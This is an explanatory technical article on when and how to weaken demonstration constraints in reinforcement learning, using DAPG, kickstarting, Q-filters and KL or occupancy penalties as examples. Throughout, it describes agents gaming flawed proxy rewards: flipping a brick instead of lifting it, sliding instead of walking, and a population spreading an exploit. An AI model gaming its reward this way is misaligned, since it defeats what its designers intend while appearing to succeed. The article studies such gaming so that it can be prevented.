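# Reducing or removing demonstration constraints once a reinforcement learning agent outperforms its demonstrators

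## What demonstration constraints are and why they are removed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Many agents also learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another program doing the task. A demonstration constraint is any training term that penalizes the agent for departing from the demonstrations, or from a policy that imitates them. Despite the name, the agent may still depart whenever the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

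Engineers add demonstration constraints because some tasks are nearly impossible to learn without them. Once the agent outperforms its demonstrators, the constraint holds it back, so engineers weaken or remove it. That is sensible as long as the reward measures what they want. If the reward has a flaw, the constraint may have kept the agent from exploiting it.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. They used no demonstration constraint, but suppose, for this example, that a person steers the arm through the task 100 times while a computer records every state and action.

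### Proxy rewards and exploits

When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the agent never learned the full task, because random movements almost never produce one. So they also rewarded the earlier steps. The agent received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm off the table, and 1.0 for stacking it. A reward like this, which the agent trains on, is a proxy reward. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, which here is one brick sitting on the other.

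In one version, described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the designers wanted the agent to lift the brick but rewarded it for the height of the brick's bottom face, so it flipped the brick over and left it on the table. This is an exploit, a strategy that earns high proxy reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment, against the designers' intent. Agents can also exploit simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

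Better reward design helps, but it rarely removes every difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy ungameable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant.

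*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a reason why flawed proxies look fine at first. Designers picture ordinary behavior and pick a reward that tracks their goal under that behavior. In the person's recordings, the bottom of the brick is high only when the gripper is holding the brick up, so its height is a good proxy there. The link breaks once the agent does something no person did. The argument for a demonstration constraint as a safeguard is that it keeps the agent near the demonstrations, where the proxy works.

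### The combined objective

The simplest way to use the recordings is behavior cloning. For each recorded state, the training program compares the policy's action with the person's and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. Reward plays no part in it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats reward and the discrepancy from an expert as two separate learning signals, and an agent under a demonstration constraint learns from both. It maximizes

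J(π) − λ · D(π, demonstrator)

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, D is some measure of distance from the demonstrator, and λ is the imitation weight, which sets how strongly that distance counts against reward. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used this form to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks from 100 human demonstrations.

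Nobody can compute J exactly for a robot, so many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward that follows an action in a state. That estimate is the Q-value, and training shifts the policy toward actions with higher Q-values. Robotics researchers still use this approach. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) maximize Q(s, a) − β‖a − ã‖², where ã is the action that a large pretrained robot model proposes and β serves the same purpose as λ.

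### Three places to measure the distance

D can mean quite different things, depending on where the training program compares the agent with the demonstrator. A behavior cloning loss compares them in the demonstrator's states:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

with sᵢ a recorded state and aᵢ the person's action in it. For the Lego arm the sum runs over at most 15,000 pairs, and in all of them the brick is the right way up. If the agent pushes the brick over from a position the person also passed through, the loss does register the push. An agent that comes at the brick from the far side escapes even that. And once the brick lies upside down, the loss has no term for anything the agent does next. Only the reward steers it from there, and the reward is the part with the flaw.

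A related problem is that a policy trained only by cloning makes small errors that lead it into states outside the recordings, where it makes larger ones. In the worst case, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the error. DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces this growth to linear by letting the student act and then asking the teacher what to do in the states the student reached. Nair and colleagues object that this requires access to an expert throughout training.

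A cheaper substitute is a reference policy, usually a clone of the demonstrator, which returns action probabilities for any state at all. The program can then measure distance in whatever states the agent itself visits. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a|s) · log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

summed over actions a. It is zero when the agent's probabilities π match the reference policy's π₀, and it grows large when the agent favors an action that the reference policy almost rules out. In the version that Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, analyze, the agent's payoff at each step is the reward minus the weighted divergence. Treat tipping the brick as a single action, and suppose the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that raises this to 0.9 pays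 about 5.9λ. Raising a common action from 0.5 to 0.9 costs only about 0.37λ.

Distillation is closely related to the KL penalty above. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson et al., 2018) also compares student and teacher in the states the student visits, but it averages over the teacher's actions. Its penalty is therefore largest when the student doesn't take actions the teacher takes, while the KL penalty is largest when the agent takes actions the reference policy would not.

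Either way, the penalty depends on the reference policy's predictions, which are unreliable in states no demonstrator visited. Rudner and colleagues found that the spread of actions predicted by neural-network clones shrinks toward zero away from the demonstrations. The penalty then becomes very large and pushes the agent toward an action the demonstrations don't support. They proposed a reference policy whose uncertainty grows in unfamiliar states, and agents trained with it learned far better on simulated locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks.

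This remedy creates a safety problem, though. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a properly uncertain imitator must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the data to rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can exploit this by taking those actions. In the Lego case, tipping the brick incurs a one-time penalty of 5.9λ. If the reference policy then has no firm prediction about an overturned brick, leaving it there adds almost no further penalty, while the flawed lifting reward gives 0.25 at every step, or 25 over 100 steps. With λ = 1, that reward far exceeds the penalty.

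A penalty on actions can also stay small while the agent reaches very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. With the best KL weight they tried, the agent's true reward was −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the reference policy's −72.6.

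They instead compare policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. A penalty on the difference between two occupancy measures rises when the patient's glucose drifts, or when the brick spends its time upside down. In the glucose simulator, the true reward was −599 without any penalty and −47.6 with the best penalty of this kind, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

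An occupancy penalty discourages an agent from departing from the demonstrations, whether or not the departure is an improvement. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that exactly matching a finite set of recordings would forbid every unrecorded combination of state and action, only because the data are limited. A robot arm could then never recover from a slip that the demonstrator happened not to make. A softer penalty allows such recoveries, but its weight has to fall in the right range. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether that range exists in small grid worlds, using three policies: a safe starting policy, one that exploits the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. The weight must be low enough that the policy trained on the true reward still scores better than the safe one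 after the penalty, and high enough that the exploiting policy does not. In many cases no weight satisfied both conditions.

### Two jobs, at different times

Early in training, a demonstration constraint helps the agent find reward at all. Nair and colleagues tested a task in which the arm must pick a block up and hold it at a target in the air. Random movements almost never grasp a block, and the comparison method without demonstrations failed completely; theirs solved the task. Xu and colleagues saw the same need on real robots. Of all the components they removed from their method, setting β to zero hurt most, since the agent then had to search the full range of possible movements with only the critic to guide it. This job comes to an end. An arm that stacks bricks reliably collects reward without help. (A constraint can also preserve skills from pretraining: *Integrating Behavior Cloning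 and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019) reports that a method which keeps the cloning loss moves from cloning to reinforcement learning without a drop in performance.)

The constraint is also meant to keep the agent away from strategies nobody intended. Cohen and colleagues describe a KL penalty toward a trusted policy as a common way to prevent undesired behavior, and note that developers of language models use one. This protection is still needed once the agent becomes skilled. If anything, unintended strategies become harder to prevent, because, as Krakovna and colleagues argue, a strong algorithm may exploit a slightly wrong specification in an intricate way that a weaker one would have missed. Engineers can therefore drop the constraint as a learning aid at roughly the point when it might start to matter as a safeguard. Nair and colleagues and Schmitt and colleagues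 added their terms to speed up learning, and anyone who follows them has an obvious test for when the learning aid is no longer needed, but no such test for the safeguard.

### Why a fixed constraint caps performance

Nair and colleagues note that a policy cannot improve much beyond the demonstrations if the cloning loss is always on, because the loss keeps pulling it back to them. Suppose, for example, that the person moves the arm at 10 cm per second, but the best speed for the task is 20. The reward falls with the square of the distance from 20, and the cloning penalty, weighted by λ, grows with the square of the distance from 10. The agent then settles at (20 + 10λ)/(1 + λ) cm per second, which is 12 with λ = 4, 15 with λ = 1 and 18 with λ = ¼. It reaches 20 only with λ = 0. More practice does not help, because these speeds already maximize the reward minus the weighted penalty.

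Schmitt and colleagues tested this on 30 simulated tasks. With a constant weight on imitating the teacher, the student scored 41.2, compared with the teacher's 39.7. The student scored 60.8 under the best schedule that reduced this weight to zero.

How much a demonstration constraint limits performance depends on its weight and on the reference, and some agents outperform their demonstrators with the constraint still in place. Xu and colleagues kept the constraint in the objective, and their robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than the expert demonstrators. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When it missed the port, it pressed and wiggled the connector in, which none of the demonstrations showed.

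The wiggle and the flipped brick both depart from what people did, and both raise the reward. Krakovna and colleagues place desirable surprises and exploits on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell them apart. A distance penalty does not separate them either, so an engineer who lowers λ to allow the wiggle also reduces the penalty for the flip.

### Mild optimization and the open question

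AI safety researchers have long discussed deliberately limiting how hard a system pursues its objective, so that errors in the objective do less harm. This is called mild optimization. In the example on GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* page, a system told to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, without trying to perfect its score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the worry behind the idea with a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without taking into account whether it causes a crash. The paper it announces proposes the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction q of a reference distribution instead of taking the maximum.

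The Alignment Forum describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Demonstration constraints are in everyday use and limit optimization in a similar way, whether or not anyone added them for that purpose. Engineers regularly remove them because they reduce performance, so they are a fair test of what happens to such a safeguard in practice.

When the score climbs after an engineer lowers λ, the agent may be doing the task better or may have found a flaw in the proxy reward, which rises either way. Telling these apart takes a measure of the true reward and, ideally, the same agent trained with and without the constraint. The constraint may also have offered little protection to begin with, as the overturned brick suggests, in which case removing it would matter less than feared. Evidence is needed on whether agents, once the constraint is removed, go on to exploit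 flaws that it had kept them from reaching.

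## Lowering the imitation weight on a schedule

Engineers usually start training with a substantial imitation weight and shrink it as training goes on, so that the demonstrations guide the agent early and constrain it less later. This is called annealing, and the engineers must choose how fast the weight falls and whether it reaches zero. Annealing loosens the constraint in every state at once, while a Q-filter applies the behavior cloning loss only where the critic assigns a higher value to the demonstrator's action than to the agent's.

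### DAPG: a weight that shrinks at every iteration

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand on four tasks: carrying a ball to a target, hammering in a nail, unlatching and opening a door, and turning a pen to a given orientation. They used 25 demonstrations per task. For most tasks, a person wearing a motion-tracking glove recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. The pen was too hard for a person to handle without being able to feel it, so those demonstrations came from a program that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning.

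Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), starts with behavior cloning. The clones usually failed. In the hammering task the clone could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then takes over, with an update g that adds two sums:

g = Σ(agent's attempts) ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ(demonstrations) ∇ log π(a|s) · w

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the change to the network that makes action a more likely in state s. A(s, a) is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The sum over the agent's own attempts makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The sum over the demonstrations makes every recorded action more likely, and w sets how strongly. With w at zero this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large w it becomes behavior cloning. DAPG sets

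w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · max A

where k counts training iterations and max A is the largest advantage among the agent's own recent actions. Ideally w would be the advantage of the recorded action itself, but calculating that takes extra attempts, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used the maximum as a stand-in. In effect, DAPG starts from the assumption that the demonstrator's actions are good ones, and λ₁ᵏ withdraws that assumption over time. Their reason for the decay is that recorded actions are at least as good as the agent's at the start, but once the agent performs about as well as the demonstrations, the extra term would only bias the gradient. That is an argument about performance, and safety plays no part in it.

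They set λ₀ to 0.1 and λ₁ to 0.95 for every task and found that the results were not very sensitive to either value. The factor λ₀λ₁ᵏ is 0.1 at the start, about 0.007 at iteration 52 and about 0.0006 at iteration 100. It halves roughly every 13.5 iterations, whether or not the agent has learned anything, and never reaches zero.

DAPG reached a 90% success rate far sooner than reinforcement learning from scratch, even though the agent trained from scratch had a shaped reward, meaning one that gives credit for partial progress:

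| Task | Iterations, DAPG | Iterations, from scratch with shaped reward | λ₀λ₁ᵏ when DAPG reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 52 | 880 | 0.007 |
| Hammer | 55 | 448 | 0.006 |
| Door | 42 | 146 | 0.012 |
| Pen | 30 | 864 | 0.021 |

One iteration is 200 attempts of two seconds each, so the ball task took just under 6 hours of simulated robot time with DAPG and 98 hours without it.

### Whether the human style outlasts the constraint

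The DAPG policies also moved more like people. Agents trained from scratch gripped the hammer strangely, twisted the wrist to unlatch the door, and picked up the ball with a finger position that Rajeswaran and colleagues describe as socially unacceptable. When the researchers changed the ball's mass and size after training, the DAPG policy performed much better than the policy trained from scratch. When they varied mass and size during training, the agent trained from scratch could not learn the task in a comparable time, while the DAPG agent learned it and became even more robust.

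The imitation weight had dropped by about 93% when the ball policy succeeded, but it was still above zero, so this doesn't show that the protection outlasts the constraint. The DAPG agents also had a sparse reward, earned only for finishing the task. Such a reward is the same for a human grip and an odd one that works equally well, so even a weak pull toward the demonstrations can determine which grip the agent learns. A weak pull would have much less effect if the odd strategy earned more.

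The difference in rewards also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the odd movements to the difficulty of turning human intuition into a shaped reward, so some of the improvement may come from dropping that reward rather than from adding demonstrations. They could not compare the methods with the sparse reward on most tasks, because the agent trained from scratch learned only the pen task with it, and that took 2,900 iterations.

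Starting from a cloned policy probably matters too, because reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps. A robot hand that already holds the hammer like a person can collect the reward without changing its grip. That grip could last long after the imitation weight is gone, but only while no small change to it earns more reward.

Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed one of these confounds by running DAPG on real robot hands with a single reward function for each task. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task by physically guiding the robot. With these demonstrations, learning to turn a valve took 3.0 hours instead of 7.4, and learning to flip a box took 1.5 instead of 4.1. They judged the DAPG behavior gentler and easier for people to follow. The DAPG policy was more robust to unfamiliar starting angles of the valve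 but less robust to random noise injected into its observations and actions.

Jain, Abbess and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor*, trained on the ball task for 800 iterations with the original settings, well past the point where the imitation weight matters. One policy trained on the full table area but had demonstrations only from a smaller region. It succeeded in 1.1% of attempts at iteration 200, 21.2% at 400, 72.6% at 600 and 88.0% at 800. By iteration 200 the factor λ₀λ₁ᵏ was about 0.0000035, so nearly all of this improvement came after the imitation weight had become negligible.

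The demonstrations still made a lasting difference, since an agent without any had made almost no progress after 800 iterations. But Jain and colleagues evaluated only success and learning speed. They did not check whether the hand still moved like a person's at iteration 800, which would have directly tested whether the protection lasted.

### Kickstarting: a trained agent as teacher

In kickstarting, the method of Schmitt and colleagues, the demonstrator is another trained agent rather than a human, so the imitation constraint may not protect against a flawed reward. A person stacking Lego bricks would not flip one over to raise its bottom face, but a teacher trained on the flawed lifting reward might, and its student would then learn the flip by imitation.

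The student minimizes

loss = RL loss + λₖ · H(π_T ‖ π_S)

where H is the cross-entropy, −Σ π_T(a|s) log π_S(a|s), summed over actions. If the teacher always turns left in some state, the penalty there is 0.69λ when the student turns left half the time and 2.3λ when it does so one time in ten. Schmitt and colleagues wanted λ to reach exactly zero after some iteration, leaving the student to maximize its own reward.

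The 30 tasks take place in simulated 3D worlds and include mazes, foraging and laser tag. The teacher was a small network and the student a much larger one. Each task's score was capped at 100, which means human-level performance, before averaging so that a few superhuman results could not dominate.

| Imitation weight | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (small network, from scratch) | 21.6 | 39.7 |
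| Student network from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 by 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |

At 1 billion frames, the schedule makes little difference, and every kickstarted agent scores between 39 and 42. By 10 billion, the gap is 20 points. With a constant imitation weight, the large network ends well below the score it reaches without a teacher. Slow schedules also lower the final score. The agent released from the teacher at 4 billion frames finished about 8 points behind the one released at 2 billion, even though it had 6 billion frames left to train.

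The numbers are probably noisy, since ending the schedule at 2 billion frames instead of 1 billion helped slightly when the weight started at 1 but lowered performance by 9 points when it started at 2. Still, the results generally favor releasing the agent from imitation early, which Schmitt and colleagues say they could not have known in advance.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) later used kickstarting at a larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They applied the distillation loss for the first four billion steps and then dropped it. The teacher's main network had 23 million parameters, and the student's had 265 million.

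### Letting the score choose the weight

Trying many schedules takes a lot of compute, so Schmitt and colleagues also let the training process tune λ. They used population-based training, which trains a group of agents in parallel. From time to time, each agent compares its performance with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent is clearly better, the first copies its network and settings, including λ. Each setting then has a fixed chance of a small random change. With this method, λ fell almost to zero by about 2 billion frames, and the student finished at 56.9, not far below the result with the best hand-made schedule.

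With several teachers, the student had a separate weight for each one. One teacher had trained on a laser tag game with a single opponent, where rewards were so rare that the teacher never learned to play. Population-based training quickly drove that teacher's weight to zero.

But the comparison uses only performance, and a teacher that doesn't use an exploit also performs worse than a student that does. Suppose two agents are learning to lift the brick. One has λ = 1 and lifts it properly. The other has λ = 0.1, learns to flip it instead and scores higher. The first agent then copies the second agent's network and its lower weight. After a few rounds, the whole population could have the exploit and hardly any constraint to discourage it.

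### Decay triggered by progress

DAPG and the linear kickstarting schedules lower the imitation weight at a preset rate, which is a problem if the engineer misjudges how fast the agent will learn. An alternative is to lower the weight when the agent shows that it no longer needs help.

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UniBYD*, did this for robot hands with two, three or five fingers that learn from recordings of human hands. They put the demonstration constraint into the reward, so the agent earns more at each step the closer its hand and the object stay to the recorded motion. The weight on this imitation reward stays at 1.0 for the first 100 training epochs. After that it can fall as soon as the agent succeeds in more than 80% of recent attempts, and from epoch 150 it can fall regardless. From then on it follows the recent success rate SR:

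weight = 1 − 2 · (SR − 0.2), limited to between 0.2 and 1

UniBYD lowers the imitation weight as the success rate rises, to 0.6 at 40% success and 0.2 at 60% or above. Meanwhile, the weight on a bonus for completing the task rises from 0.2 to as much as 3. If the success rate drops, the imitation weight goes back up, which would not happen under a purely time-based schedule. UniBYD also uses a time-based schedule for the first 150 epochs, when the simulator executes a blend of the policy's action and the recorded one, and the recorded share falls steadily to zero.

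Tian and colleagues' settings suggest that the remaining weight of 0.2 still matters, though they call its influence nearly negligible. For a five-fingered hand, the imitation reward can reach about 11.8 per step before a penalty for energy use. At a weight of 0.2, that is up to 2.4 per step over several hundred steps, compared with a one-time completion bonus of 60. More than half of the imitation reward is for keeping the object on its recorded path, so the hand is fairly free to find its own grip, while the object still has to go where the person took it. Keeping that part of the constraint seems sensible.

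Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a different trigger in *EaDex*. They recorded human hands with a single depth camera and trained three robot hands to open three objects: a box, a waffle iron and a mixer. Two reward terms depend on the demonstrations, one for matching the recorded hand pose and one for matching the recorded commands. Training multiplies both weights by a factor below one each time the reward for touching the object properly and the length of the attempts, averaged over recent epochs, both exceed a threshold. It waits a minimum time between cuts, keeps the weights above a floor and never raises them again.

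Average success over the nine combinations of hand and object was 23.5% with fixed weights and 36.5% with annealing. Some of that gain may reflect poor demonstrations, since single-camera recordings are noisy and Zhao and colleagues say fixed weights pass the noise on. On cleaner recordings, annealing raised the success measure from 9.0 to 57.9 for a ketchup bottle, from 9.1 to 23.0 for a waffle iron and from 28.1 to 35.1 for a mixer. The ketchup result varied widely between runs (±28), and Zhao and colleagues took the unannealed figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that method.

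Neither group compared its trigger with a well-chosen clock. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, did, with language models that learn to follow household instructions, shop online and run simple science experiments in text environments. A smaller model, already trained on the same tasks, serves as the teacher. The imitation weight is

λ = max(1 − student's success rate / teacher's success rate, 0)

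If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, a student at 15% has λ = 0.75 and a student at 45% has λ = 0.25. When the student's recent average reaches 60%, training permanently stops using the teacher.

An experiment supported their choice to tie the weight to this gap. They trained student models of several skill levels for 15 steps each, with and without the teacher. The teacher helped less the closer the student was to its level, and it hurt students that were already ahead.

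The gap-based rule averaged 69.7% success. A linear schedule that ended at step 80 of 150 averaged 63.5%, and one that ended at the steps where the gap-based rule had dropped the teacher averaged 63.9%. A linear schedule ending at step 20 reached 68.3%, while step 40 gave only 59.6%. There is no obvious reason for step 40 to be worse than both 20 and 60. Huang and colleagues tested a single trained model three times for each schedule instead of repeating the training, so the 1.4-point gap between the gap-based rule and the step-20 schedule could easily be chance. The benefit they can fairly claim is that nobody has to search for the right end point.

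For safety, the choice of trigger matters more than a few points of success. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, so an exploit cannot speed it up. A trigger based on progress can fire too early if the agent can raise the signal without doing the task. In EaDex, for example, a hand that kept its fingers in the right places on a closed box might meet both conditions without opening it, and the weights would then fall while the agent still needed the demonstrations. UniBYD has a better safeguard at the start, because in the early phase an attempt counts as a success only if the key fingertips and the object both stay near the recorded motion. The agent has to imitate well before the success rate can loosen the constraint, at least until epoch 150.

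### What the training curves show

When the weight falls too slowly, the score typically rises quickly and then flattens near the teacher's level. This happened with the constant kickstarting weights and with the fixed weight that Huang and colleagues tried, where the student's success rate leveled off around the teacher's on all three tasks. Tian and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a task where the hand pours liquid from a mug. A method that relied on imitation improved quickly for 25 minutes, then stalled at about 40% success. Their annealed agent also reached about 40%, but it pulled ahead after 30 minutes and ended near 80%.

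Starting the imitation weight too high can hurt early training. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compares four schedules for language models learning to reason. In two of them the weight reached zero at step 200, but one started ten times higher, and its reward stayed low early in training. The one that started lower had the best final reward of the four. It beat a schedule that reached zero only at the last step, which suggests that the agent needs some time to train on reward alone.

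When the weight drops too fast, most of the agent's attempts should fail and give it little reward to learn from, which is the problem the demonstrations were meant to solve. There is less evidence for this. Tian and colleagues got 98% success on one task with their default starting point for the completion bonus, 82% when they started it much earlier and 87% when they started it much later. But linear schedules that ended early did well in kickstarting and in Huang and colleagues' experiments. An engineer who only wants a high score will usually prefer to remove the imitation constraint early.

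Lowering the imitation weight can make training less stable. *ANCHOR* (2026), which studies agents that learn first from recorded data and then from practice, reports that a fixed cloning weight of 10 gave steadier training on a pen-turning task than its own method, but lower final success. In most other comparisons, fixed weights do worse. In *ATOD* (2026), which studies language-model agents, holding the weights constant lowered the smallest model's success from 82.8% to 75.8%.

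An exploit that an agent found soon after release could produce the same stall and jump as the pouring agent's curve.

### Whether anyone looked for exploits

None of the groups that tested these robot and game schedules set out to measure exploits or trained on a reward with a known flaw. Most reported a score or a success rate. In the kickstarting results, task scores are capped at human level, so a score of 500 counts the same as 100, which could hide an exploit.

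Tian and colleagues came closest to an independent check. They showed 100 volunteers and several AI models images of each attempt, without revealing whether it had succeeded, and asked them to rate how well the movement suited the robot hand. On one task, the annealed policy scored 9.12 out of 10, against 7.65 without annealing. They also ran their policies on real hands, where tricks that exploit simulator bugs should fail. The policies succeeded in 93 of 150 trials (62%), compared with over 95% in simulation. The failures they list are ordinary ones, such as knocking the object over or dropping it. Several departures from human technique were clearly improvements. For example, the robot's fingers were too wide for three to fit through a mug handle, so the policy used two.

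Sometimes a standard measure happens to detect a possible exploit. In *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly to a goal by camera, guided by a teacher with access to the full simulation state. They lowered the KL coefficient linearly from 0.95 to 0. The drone earned 10 for arriving, lost 1 for a collision and lost a tiny amount at each step. At every step, it also received 0.1 times how much closer it was to the goal than at the start.

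If the goal is 10 meters away, a drone that hovers one meter short of it receives a reward of 0.9 per step. After 12 steps this adds up to more than the arrival bonus, and an attempt can last 5,000 steps. Unless the agent heavily discounts later rewards, it would therefore earn more by hovering than by arriving. Yet in the easiest test scenes the trained drone arrived in 91.5% of flights and collided in 2.5%, so it could have hovered in only about 6%. The agent apparently did not exploit this flaw in the reward after it was released from its teacher. That can't be credited to the constraint, because a standard agent with no teacher did not hover either and crashed in 87% of flights.

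Image generators, by contrast, produce output that anyone can inspect. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a method that keeps an older copy of the model during training and updates it gradually. Updating the copy quickly made training converge sooner, but the KL divergence became large and unstable. The images became plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied a reward for legible text but lost the rest of the scene.

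## Imitating only where the demonstration looks better

An agent rarely overtakes its demonstrators everywhere at once, so a single annealed weight will be too strong in some states and too weak in others. A robot arm may learn to grasp a block faster than any person did but still need the demonstrations to learn how to let go without knocking the tower over. The Q-filter, which Nair and colleagues introduced for their block-stacking arm, switches the behavior cloning loss on or off for each recorded state, depending on the critic's estimates.

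### How the Q-filter works

The training program keeps two buffers. The replay buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state for every step the agent takes. The demonstration buffer stores the 100 human demonstrations in the same format. For each update, the program draws 1,024 steps from the replay buffer and 128 from the demonstration buffer.

It uses all of these steps to train the critic. For a step with reward r and next state s′, it computes a target

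y = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

and adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y. The discount factor γ is 0.98, so reward that comes one step later counts 2% less. Q(s, a) therefore estimates the reward that follows if the agent takes action a now and then goes back to its own policy. The reward r is the proxy reward, and nothing else in the formula tells the critic what the designers want.

The program then adjusts the policy. It moves the policy toward actions with higher Q-values, with a weight of 0.001. For the 128 demonstration steps it also lowers a filtered cloning loss, with a weight of 1/128:

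L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

The first factor is the ordinary cloning loss. The second is an indicator, which equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore pulls the agent toward the person's action at full strength where the critic rates that action higher, and not at all where the critic rates the agent's action even slightly higher.

Both weights stay the same throughout training. The constraint weakens only because the indicator drops to 0 in more and more states, and it can return in any of those states if the agent gets worse there. The critic also keeps training on the demonstrations after the cloning loss has switched off.

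### Results on block stacking

For stacks of two or three blocks, Nair and colleagues gave the arm a sparse reward, earned only when every block was in place. For taller towers, they mostly used a step reward, which counts the blocks in place. They also used hindsight experience replay, which stores each failed attempt a second time as if the block's final position had been the goal. In some runs, labeled "resets" in the table, they started some training attempts from states inside a demonstration.

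| Blocks and reward | Q-filter method | Q-filter method with resets | Cloning only | Reinforcement learning only | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

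With three blocks, the method succeeded 99% of the time and cloning 1%, although the demonstrations included mistakes such as dropped blocks. Cloning first and then switching to reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone, because updates based on the untrained critic destroyed the reasonable cloned policy almost immediately.

These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show what the filter contributes. To test this, Nair and colleagues removed the indicator and applied the cloning loss everywhere. The agent then learned more slowly on three blocks, but the results on taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the step reward gives the agent more to learn from, so imperfect demonstrations do less damage. They could run each method only twice for four and five blocks and once for six, so chance may also explain some of the mixed results.

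Removing the cloning loss altogether did much more harm. Learning took about twice as long on three blocks and failed on the longer tasks. With four blocks, the agent placed one more block and then paused, because continuing risked knocking over blocks already earning reward. Demonstrations evidently matter a great deal in this task, but the evidence that filtering them matters is weaker.

### Early critic errors and abrupt switching

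At the start of training the critic is close to a random function, so its comparisons are close to coin flips. The filter can then discard good demonstrations just when the agent needs them most. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, saw this with a simulated arm that learned to push a block from 120 demonstrations. The plain filter removed most of the demonstrations from the cloning loss and slowed learning. They added a tolerance margin ε, so that the loss stays on when

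Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε · |Q(s, π(s))|

They set ε to 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot. If the critic gives the agent's action a value of 4.2, the imitation loss still applies to any demonstrated action valued above 4.12 in simulation or above 3.78 on the real robot. They also suggest starting with a large ε and gradually shrinking it, which would bring back a schedule.

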